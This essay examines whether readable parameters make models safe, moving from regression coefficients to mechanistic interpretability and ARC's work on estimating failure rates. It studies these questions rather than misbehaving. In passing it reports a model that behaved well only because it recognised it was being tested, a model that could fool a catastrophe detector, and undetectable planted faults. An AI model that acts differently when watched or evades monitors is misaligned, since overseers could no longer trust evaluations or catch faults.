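# Do readable parameters make a model safe? Lessons from regression coefficients for neural network interpretability

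## The claim that readable parameters make a model safe

A statistical model is a formula that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and diagnoses, into a prediction, such as the chance of death. The formula contains numbers called parameters, which a fitting procedure chooses so that the predictions closely match past data. Linear and logistic regression models often have few enough parameters to list on one page. Banks, hospitals and courts use these models, and many statisticians and regulators consider them auditable because an inspector can read the whole model before anyone relies on it.

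A neural network, the kind of model behind modern AI systems, also has parameters. Its owner can print every one, but there may be billions, and people learn little from reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what a trained network computes and how, hope to make networks readable part by part. Some hope this will make networks safe in the way that regressions are supposed to be. Since they take regression as their standard, we should ask whether regressions were ever safe in that way.

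### Two regressions

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs. With two inputs the formula is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where ŷ is the prediction, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and b₀ is a constant. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the prediction per unit of its input, with the other inputs in the model held fixed.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a pneumonia patient will stay. Let x₁ be the patient's age minus 50, in decades, and let x₂ be 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 otherwise. With the invented values b₀ = 3, b₁ = 0.8 and b₂ = 1.5, the prediction for a 70-year-old is 3 + 1.6 + 1.5 = 6.1 days with asthma and 4.6 days without it.

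Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes. The weighted sum now gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability p divided by 1 − p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Let p be the chance that the patient dies, and take b₀ = −4, b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = −0.7 (again invented). A 70-year-old without asthma has log-odds of −3, a risk of 4.7%. With asthma, the log-odds fall to −3.7 and the risk to 2.4%. For a 90-year-old, the risk is 11.9% without asthma and 6.3% with it. The coefficient on asthma is −0.7 at both ages, which roughly halves the odds, but the risk falls by 2.3 percentage points at 70 and by 5.6 at 90. So even here the reader has to know that the coefficient measures a change in log-odds rather than in risk.

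### The argument

People seldom write out the step from "readable" to "safe". It needs four premises:

1. An auditor can see every parameter of the model.
2. Each parameter has a definite meaning.
3. That meaning lets the auditor predict what the model will do, and what will follow from acting on its output.
4. The prediction covers every case that matters.

If all four premises hold, the auditor can issue a safety guarantee, meaning a statement that a specified harm cannot occur, or occurs at most at a stated rate, over a stated set of cases. Later sections test these premises against evidence from regression and neural networks.

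A model has parameter-level transparency when an auditor can inspect every fitted number in it. The hospital's regression has it, and so does a network with a hundred billion parameters if the owner hands over the file. When a model lacks it, the reason is usually commercial secrecy, which can hide a simple model as well as a complicated one. Seeing the parameters is the easy part, so the argument that they make a model safe depends mainly on meaning, prediction and coverage.

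A weaker claim is that readable parameters make faults easier to find. People often defend this claim instead when someone challenges the strong one. It can be true without guaranteeing that the model is safe.

### What a guarantee can be about

The −0.7 on asthma supports a guarantee about the model's outputs. An auditor can prove from the sign alone that the model never gives a patient with asthma a higher risk than a patient of the same age without it. The proof covers every age, including ages missing from the data. (How far output bounds of this kind reach is a question for the next section.)

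The same number does not show that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, though it seems to. The numbers above are invented, but the minus sign comes from a real case. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a finding by Rich Caruana and colleagues that a model of pneumonia deaths assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively.

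If a hospital used those predictions to decide who needs urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept them alive, and some could die. This could happen even though the predictions were accurate on past patients and the coefficient was computed correctly.

Credit scoring shows a milder harm. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. As Lipton points out, borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in the score by regularly requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their score without improving their ability to repay.

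Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, explicitly says that an "explanation" in this literature describes how a model works, not how the world works. Other writers conflate the two. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) states that interpretability can act as "an insurance that only meaningful variables infer the output", which would guarantee true causality in the model's reasoning. The asthma coefficient is a counterexample, because asthma is a meaningful variable and its coefficient is easy to read, yet the causal reading is wrong.

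(A defender of readable models can fairly answer that −0.7 on asthma is just the sort of thing a doctor would spot and query. That answer supports the weaker claim, and only as far as doctors do spot such things, on which experiments with human readers have something to tell.)

### Who holds the claim for simple models, and who doubts it

Rudin is the best-known advocate of inherently interpretable models, whose form the designer restricts so that people can follow them, for instance by allowing only a few terms. The usual alternative is to fit a black box and then fit a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model cannot be fully faithful to the first, because if it were, nobody would need the first. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases it gets wrong.

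Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences has similar error rates. Using more factors also creates more chances for mistakes, since people type the answers in by hand. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, the share of forms with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for forms with three entries. With a readable model, a judge could also see which factors are missing. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

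These are good reasons to prefer the three rules, but they don't guarantee safety, and Rudin does not claim that they do. Her policy proposal is also comparative: for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. She has since taken a stronger position on accuracy. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she argued in an April 2026 keynote that many models, some of them simple, can predict noisy outcomes such as loan default or re-arrest with nearly equal accuracy, so institutions have no excuse for defaulting to opaque ones.

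Regulators lean the same way, with qualifications. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), grades common techniques in *Annexe 2* of its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. *Annexe 2* recommends linear regression for highly regulated sectors because it is "simpler to calculate and have oversight over", but warns that many inputs make it less interpretable. It places logistic regression a little lower because its coefficients have to be interpreted through log-odds, and puts neural networks near the bottom. The wider guidance has been under review since a change in the law in June 2025.

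In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators replaced their fifteen-year-old rules with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance lists complexity among the things that raise a model's inherent risk, but the regulators add that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. As in the pneumonia case, reading the coefficients would not reveal the consequences of using the model. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

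*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, goes further towards accepting opaque models. It acknowledges that complex models would struggle to comply with existing rules, but suggests that supervisors may have to trade some explainability for performance. For models that set a bank's regulatory capital, one safeguard it suggests is a floor on the output, which works whether or not anyone can read the model. By contrast, *Epistemic Compression* (2026) predicts that by 2031 regulators will move towards favouring models built from domain principles over explanations added afterwards.

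Lipton first questions the word "interpretable", which he splits into three properties. A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the fitting procedure, for example a proof that it always reaches a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these properties.

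Linear regression has a clear advantage over neural networks only in algorithmic transparency. No one can simulate a regression with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to simulate. Heavily engineered inputs undermine decomposability, because a coefficient is hard to interpret when its input is. Even a coefficient on an ordinary input can change meaning with the other inputs in the model. Lipton notes that the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency also don't concern what happens when people act on the model.

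Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, reject the claim that linear models are unconditionally interpretable, saying it confuses ease of computation with understanding. Anyone can add up weighted values of blood pressure, temperature and body mass index, but the sum has no physical meaning. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, list eight difficulties, some more serious than others. Their complaint that a linear model cannot explain an individual case seems mistaken, since multiplying each coefficient by that person's input gives that input's contribution. Their objection about correlated inputs is stronger, because reading a coefficient "with the others held fixed" relies on a comparison that the data may hardly contain.

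### The parts of a network

A neural network repeats the regression step many times. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple curve. A single unit with the logistic curve is logistic regression. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The multipliers in these sums are called weights, and they stay fixed after training. An activation is an internal number the network computes for a particular input, so it changes from one input to the next.

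The likeness to regression weakens after the first layer. Someone at the hospital chose "age" and "asthma" as inputs and knows what they are, but nobody chose the activations that feed the second layer, so a weight there multiplies an unlabeled number. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that single neurons and parameters "often fail to map cleanly onto functionally meaningful roles". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard explanation, which is that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Researchers call this packing superposition.

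Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, a particular mixture of many neurons, that they take to represent one concept. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case those features would be 3% of the total or less.

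A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out one behaviour. Amodei describes a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, where a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers test such explanations by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component or replace its output and see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. They might copy the supposed "state" activation from a question about Oakland into the Dallas run and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. These interventions test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make faithfulness part of their definition of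 the field, which admits only causal explanations that evidence could prove wrong.

### The hope for networks, and the doubt

A compiled computer program also looks like a meaningless run of numbers, but a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code. The most ambitious hope in mechanistic interpretability is to do the same for weights, then read the result like a program to check that it contains nothing harmful. This is the most demanding version of the four-premise argument, since it requires naming billions of parts and making sure that none has been missed.

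In April 2025, Amodei described a more modest goal for Anthropic, that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He would also bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A scan that finds most problems is a diagnostic tool. To guarantee safety, it would need a stated miss rate over a stated set of cases, and "most" specifies neither. In places he hopes for something stronger, such as bounds on a model's possible errors or a systematic block on all jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). His evidence is an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This result is encouraging for detecting planted faults, but it gives no miss rate for faults that nobody planted.

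Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team and was once more hopeful, argued in 2025 that no current line of research, including interpretability, will yield highly reliable safeguards for systems far more intelligent than people. His strongest objection is that failing to find a circuit for deception proves little, although finding one would be informative. The tools are known to miss things, and researchers have no answer key for measuring how much they miss. Even understanding 99% of a model might not be enough, because nobody can tell what the last 1% does until they have understood it. Nanda presents his conclusion as an uncertain forecast and still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

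Nanda later gave up complete coverage as a working goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes an Anthropic model that scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. This let them resume testing without a map of the model. Nanda's own team found that SAEs help when a researcher has no idea what is going on and wants hypotheses, but that much simpler tools work better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) is more critical, attributing the field's poor results to a flawed founding assumption. It also notes that Google DeepMind researchers had deprioritised SAEs that March.

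### Rerunning a network and observing the world

Interpretability researchers have an advantage that most users of regression lack. They can run a network twice on the same input, change one activation the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. When Anthropic increased the activation of a single feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. An epidemiologist cannot rerun last winter with the asthma patients on ordinary treatment, and would not be allowed to even if it were possible. Randomised trials settle some questions, but epidemiologists and economists mostly have to infer causes from what they observe, using assumptions.

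Being able to intervene on a network helps researchers check claims about the network, but not the consequences of using it. The coefficient in the pneumonia study was read as a claim about patients, who are outside the model, whereas a circuit is a claim about the network itself, which researchers can run and change. In the analogy, then, the network corresponds to the patients, and the dictionary of features or the circuit diagram corresponds to the regression. Where economists have misread coefficients because they could not intervene, interpretability researchers can correct their readings by experiment, provided their interventions resemble something the network does when left alone. They cannot run the same kind of experiment on a hospital that acts on the network's answers.

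## What the parameters can prove about a model's outputs

The argument that readable parameters make a model safe is strongest when the harm is a bad output. Suppose a lender needs to know whether its scoring model ever gives more than 10 points, or a hospital needs to know whether predicted risk ever falls with age. If the model is linear, an auditor can answer either question from the coefficients, without data and without trusting whoever built the model.

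### The worst case of a linear score

Write the score as

s = b₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where b₀ is the intercept (the constant) and each w is the coefficient, or weight, on one input. Suppose each input xⱼ can take any value from a lower limit lⱼ to an upper limit uⱼ. Mathematicians call this set of inputs a box. Inside a box the inputs vary independently, so the score is highest when every term wⱼxⱼ is as high as it can go. A term with a positive weight peaks at the upper limit of its input, and a term with a negative weight peaks at the lower limit. So

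highest s = b₀ + max(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + max(wₖlₖ, wₖuₖ)

and the lowest score takes the smaller product from each pair instead.

For example, let s = 2 + 0.8a − 0.5b, with a from 0 to 10 and b from 0 to 4. The term 0.8a ranges from 0 to 8, and −0.5b ranges from −2 to 0. The highest score is 2 + 8 + 0 = 10, at a = 10 and b = 0, and the lowest is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0, at a = 0 and b = 4. These limits are exact because the score reaches both of them. A box with 30 inputs has more than a billion corners, but the formula needs only 60 multiplications, two per input.

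Logistic regression works the same way, because the probability always rises with the log-odds. The invented pneumonia model has log-odds of −4 + 0.5x₁ − 0.7x₂, where x₁ is age minus 50, in decades, and x₂ is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 otherwise. For ages 20 to 100, the log-odds run from −6.2 to −1.5, so the predicted risk is always between 0.2% and 18.2%.

As with the asthma coefficient, an auditor can also read monotonicity from a coefficient's sign, meaning that the output only moves one way as an input rises. Here, raising a always raises the score. One sign is no longer enough if the model includes products of inputs. With an added term 0.1ab, one more unit of b changes the score by −0.5 + 0.1a, which is negative when a is below 5 and positive when a is above 5. The auditor then has to read two coefficients together, which is still easy.

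The proof applies only to inputs inside the box, so the software must reject any outside it, such as an age of 70 mistyped as 700. The box can also contain combinations of inputs that never occur. If b were always at least 0.3a, for example, the highest possible score would be 8.5, at a = 10 and b = 3. The bound of 10 would still be true, but looser than necessary. For a linear model, the auditor can add this constraint and find the exact maximum by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear limits.

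### Distance from a trusted model

Knowing that scores lie between 0 and 10 doesn't tell the auditor whether 10 is a sensible score for the person who gets it. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, handle this by comparing the model with a second one that people already trust. They define the maximum deviation as

the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

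f is the new model, and f₀ is the trusted one, called the reference model. D measures how far apart two outputs are. C is the certification set, meaning every input the model might conceivably receive. It includes very unlikely inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, because the aim is to find the worst case, however rare. The reference model might be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, a medical device that a regulator has approved, or just a constant.

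Suppose the reference for the score above is r = 3 + 0.5a. The difference, s − r = −1 + 0.3a − 0.5b, is also linear, so the box formula applies. The difference ranges from −3 to 2, and the maximum deviation is 3, at a = 0 and b = 4. The maximum deviation would be 5 with a constant reference of 5, and 0 with a copy of the model as the reference. The same model can therefore look close to normal or far from it, depending on what the auditor compares it with. If the trusted pneumonia model also had a coefficient of −0.7 on asthma, the comparison would give the auditor no reason to investigate asthma.

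The calculation is exact for several kinds of model that people consider interpretable. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. To compare two trees, the auditor only has to compare the groups that overlap, which takes at most 300 comparisons if one tree has 20 groups and the other has 15. An additive model replaces each straight-line term with a curve but still adds one term per input, so the auditor can find the worst value of each curve separately. Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees, have too many overlapping combinations to list, so Wei and colleagues use a search that gives an upper and a lower limit on the deviation whenever it stops.

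An auditor who cannot use the model's structure at all can only try inputs and look for large deviations. Even for functions that change at a limited rate, the error bound that Wei and colleagues derive for this search shrinks only as q^(−1/(d+2)), where q is the number of queries and d is the number of input variables. With ten input variables, halving the possible error takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many queries. The readable model has a measurable advantage here, since the linear formula needs no search.

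Wei and colleagues do not treat a large deviation as proof of danger. Their method identifies cases for a person to judge. In their mortgage example, experts have approved a decision tree for deciding applications, and the lender is considering an additive model instead. Compared with the tree, the new model most raises the chance of approval for people whose debt payments take more than 52% of their income but who asked for a preapproval. An expert might well prefer the tree in those cases. The tree also gives everyone in one mixed group a 65.2% chance of approval, while the new model gives a much lower chance to those in the group with low incomes and loans as large as the value of the property. There the expert might prefer the new model.

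### Why the method stops scaling

Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once the auditor knows which units are at zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula. A ReLU network is therefore linear in pieces, and within any one piece the auditor can read off the coefficients and find the worst case as before. But there can be too many pieces to check each one.

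Take one input x between 0 and 1, and a layer with two ReLU units that computes

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0, so it has two linear pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy of the layer makes the output rise and fall twice, which gives four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. After 20 copies, the network has 40 ReLU units and 1,048,576 pieces, although its weights are the same few numbers repeated.

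An auditor could avoid analyzing each piece separately by applying the box formula one layer at a time, using the output range of each layer as the box for the next. This is fast and never misses a bad output, but the bounds can be very loose. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but the layer-by-layer method gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two units as if they varied independently. Over many layers, the bounds can become too loose to be useful.

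No method is likely to remove the difficulty in general. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking a linear claim about the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete. An auditor who is given an input that breaks the claim can easily confirm it, but no known method finds such inputs quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. This result is about the hardest cases, and Katz and colleagues also built a solver that they used to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Proofs about useful small networks are therefore possible, but the computing time can grow far faster than the network, which never happens with a linear score.

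### Estimating how often a network fails

An auditor might ask how often a network fails on inputs from a known distribution, rather than whether it can ever fail. The usual way to estimate this is to run the network on N random inputs from that distribution and count the failures. The estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the test reveals very little about failures much rarer than one in N.

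Knowing how the network works could do much better, at least in principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so someone would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure it directly. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying takes about three million. (Everything depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.)

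The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Its researchers conjecture, in what they call the matching sampling principle, that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computing, if it is given suitable advice about the model's structure. They don't expect people to understand the advice, which could be as long as the network and just as hard to follow. If they succeed, they may get reliable estimates of a network's failure rate without making the network readable.

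The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones its researchers have studied longest take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. Every parameter is available to download, but that has not made the networks easy to understand.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC works through has ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Its two hidden units are ReLUs that carry information from one number to the next. Two weights bring in the new number, four connect the hidden units to themselves and each other, and four produce the scores for the two positions. The network picks the position with the higher score.

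ARC built one version by hand, and it is right every time. Its first hidden unit ends up holding how far x₁ exceeds x₀, or zero if it doesn't, and the second unit does the same with the inputs swapped. If the inputs are 3 and then 1, the hidden units end at 0 and 2, and the output weights turn these into scores of −2 and 2. The second position has the higher score, which is correct.

The trained network does almost the same thing. ARC first rescaled its hidden units, which does not change its outputs, so that the input weights became +1 and −1. From the signs and rough sizes of the other weights, the researchers could then prove that on each linear piece the difference between the two scores is

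a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive

A perfect network would switch its answer exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. In four of the six pieces, the larger of the two coefficients keeps the answer right throughout. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the switching line in each piece by roughly 1/4,096 of a radian from x₀ = x₁.

The network fails only on inputs in these two thin wedges. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve that treats every direction in the x₀–x₁ plane alike, so the error rate is the combined angle of the wedges divided by the full circle:

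(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Getting the same precision from samples would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The researchers worked out from the weights both how often the network fails and on which inputs, which is a good example of what readable parameters are supposed to make possible.

ARC also has a test for whether an explanation is complete. It compares the number of bits of surprising fact the explanation takes from the weights with the number of bits of selection that went into training. Here the signs and size comparisons account for 14 bits, the four well-behaved pieces for 4, and the near-equality in the other two for 22. The total of 40 is plausibly about the amount of selection in training, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

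The next network has 32 parameters and four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, an explanation that covered every linear piece would be too long to be a good one, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle similar pieces together. The result was about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than with the first one. The analysis let the researchers build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

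The third network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. A patient person could work through one input by hand in fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so the network is just about simulatable in Lipton's terms.

The researchers could interpret some of the network's units. One approximately holds the largest number before the most recent one, or zero if all of those are negative. Another holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. A third holds the largest number so far minus the most recent one, and two more do the same but each skip one earlier position. Skipping a position is useful for the task because the maximum without the largest number is the second-largest. Dropping the 9 from 3, 9 and 7, for instance, leaves a maximum of 7. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

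But it couldn't explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 hidden units have dense connections that nobody has matched to parts of the hand-built version. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how the errors add up. So the researchers know what some of the units do, but that isn't enough to derive the 95.3% from the weights.

### Whether anyone has met the challenge

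ARC posed a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Outside volunteers have since described more of the network's units, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign that anyone has produced such an estimate.

There has been progress on the easier problem of networks whose weights are random, as they are before training starts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that starts from the distribution of the inputs and tracks approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also gave usable estimates for some events 100 times rarer than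 sampling could pick up. But the method relies on the weights being random. It does not track the specific patterns that training creates, and every network that anyone would want to audit is trained. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu opened a prize contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which is also about random networks.

The weights may not contain enough usable information. The technical paper behind the random-network result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that methods for trained networks will probably need a record of the training process as well as the weights. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), giving a personal view in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), agrees that this is probably necessary and admits that ARC does not fully understand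 any non-trivial case of learned structure. A theoretical result, based on standard cryptographic assumptions, also shows that someone who trains a network can plant certain faults that no feasible inspection will find, even with access to all the weights.

The matching sampling principle is still a conjecture. ARC had hoped for something stronger, that a mechanistic method could always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this stronger claim is very likely false, because an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related statement. They see this as only a small setback for the original principle.

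In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director writes that nobody can predict from the way GPT-5.6 works how often it will solve a certain kind of maths problem, although anyone can measure the rate by running the model. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A mechanistic estimate can be wrong, as the example of the three conditions showed, so some researchers want a proof. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to report the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

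One way to prove such a bound is to run the network on every possible input. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers from a vocabulary of 64. Running them all gives an exact bound without requiring any understanding of the network, but it becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Gross and colleagues looked for compact proofs, which use an explanation of the network to cover many inputs at once. If the auditor can show, for example, that the network always pays most attention to the largest number, they don't need to check every list separately.

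This gives a way to score explanations, since a good one should make the proof short while keeping the proven accuracy close to the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They also had trouble, as ARC did with its 432-parameter network, because small unexplained leftovers add up.

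For example, suppose the explained part of a network favours the right answer by 3 points, and each unexplained part could shift the result by at most 0.5. With four unexplained parts, the total shift is at most 2, so the proof works. With ten, it could be as much as 5, and the proof fails. The ten shifts may largely cancel out, leaving the network's answer right, but we can't use this in a proof unless we can explain why they cancel.

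Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Their proof took about a third as long as checking every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier papers had looked reasonable but gave no useful bound. Compact proofs are therefore a demanding test of an explanation, and an auditor could rely on them, but so far they work on networks and tasks small enough that checking every input is also practical.

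### Whether the output was the right thing to predict

In all of these cases, someone had already decided what a good output was. For example, the second-largest number in a list is a matter of fact, so an accurate network is a good one. But most models that affect people predict a proxy for what their users care about.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, and race was not one of its inputs.

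But about $1,800 a year less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score that brought automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

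If the model had been a linear regression with every coefficient visible, an auditor could have proved that its predictions stayed within a sensible range, never fell as diagnoses were added, and stayed close to those of an older cost model. Even if all these proofs were correct, the programme would still have passed over sicker patients. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own simple regressions on the same data. Two of these were equally readable, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the one that predicted total cost and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions.

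Statisticians call the exact quantity a claim is about its estimand. The estimand that mattered here was health need, but the bound was on predicted cost. The auditor could not have found this mistake by reading the coefficients, because it was in the choice of what to predict.

Neural networks have the same problem. ARC's plan for preventing catastrophes relies on a second system, a detector, that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The plan uses a mechanistic estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm, but ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. If the estimate is one alarm per million outputs, and the detector raises no false alarms but misses nine out of ten catastrophes, then the true rate of catastrophes is ten per million. Estimating the alarm rate more precisely would not reveal this.

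## Whether readers of the parameters find the faults

The fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found was in the choice of what to predict, not in the coefficients. Other faults are in the coefficients, like the minus sign on asthma, and these ought to be the easiest to find in a readable model. But readable parameters only make it possible to look. To correct a bad coefficient, someone has to read it, work out what it implies, recognise that the implication is wrong and have the authority to change the model.

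### Working out what a coefficient implies

In *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth tested how well economists, who should find the task easy, interpret regression results. They emailed 3,013 members of economics departments around the world, and 257 completed the survey. Their working paper, *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), gives the full design.

Soyer and Hogarth showed each economist a regression of a payoff Y on one costly choice X, based on 1,000 observations. They told the economists to assume that the model was a very good description of reality, so confounders and bad data were not a concern. In the standard version, the coefficient on X was 1.001, with a standard error of 0.033 (roughly how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample). The constant was 0.32, and R², the share of the variation in Y that the model accounts for, was 0.50. Among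 other things, Soyer and Hogarth asked how large X must be for a person to have a 95% chance of a positive payoff.

With a coefficient so close to 1 and such a small standard error, it looks as if almost any positive X will do. But the coefficient describes the average payoff, and individual payoffs scatter widely around it. The economists could work out the size of the scatter from R² and the standard deviation of Y, which was 40.78:

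√(40.78² × 0.5) ≈ 29

On a bell curve, 95% of outcomes lie above a point 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The average payoff therefore has to be at least 1.645 × 29, or about 47.7, which requires an X of about 47. Of the 39 economists who answered this question, 72% gave a number below 10.

Another group saw a noisier version with an R² of 0.25. The correct answer was above 80, but 67% still answered below 10. Adding a scatter plot and printing the size of the scatter lowered the share to 61% in the standard version and 41% in the noisier one. Answers improved most when Soyer and Hogarth removed the coefficients and left only the scatter plot. Then 3% answered below 10 in the standard version and 7% in the noisier one. These economists finished in roughly half the time the first two groups took, although most complained that they had too little information.

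These groups were small, and with a 9% response rate the volunteers may not represent the profession. Still, the mistake doesn't seem to come from carelessness, since 84% of those given the standard version correctly said that someone with X = 1 has about an even chance of a payoff above 1.001. They understood the coefficient as an average, then used it to answer a question that needed a different number. Among those who saw regression tables, senior respondents and frequent users of regression did no better than the others. Econometricians did better than most, but only about half of them answered accurately. This matters for safety because an auditor usually wants to know how likely a bad outcome is in a single case, and a coefficient and its standard error are not enough to work that out.

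Logistic regression is also harder to interpret because, as the asthma coefficient illustrated, the same coefficient changes different people's risks by different amounts. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can affect a decision. With a coefficient of 1.61, one more unit of the input raises Alice's risk from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 63%. If the model's users treat a risk of 50% or more as high, only Bob becomes high risk, and neither of them could tell this from the coefficient alone.

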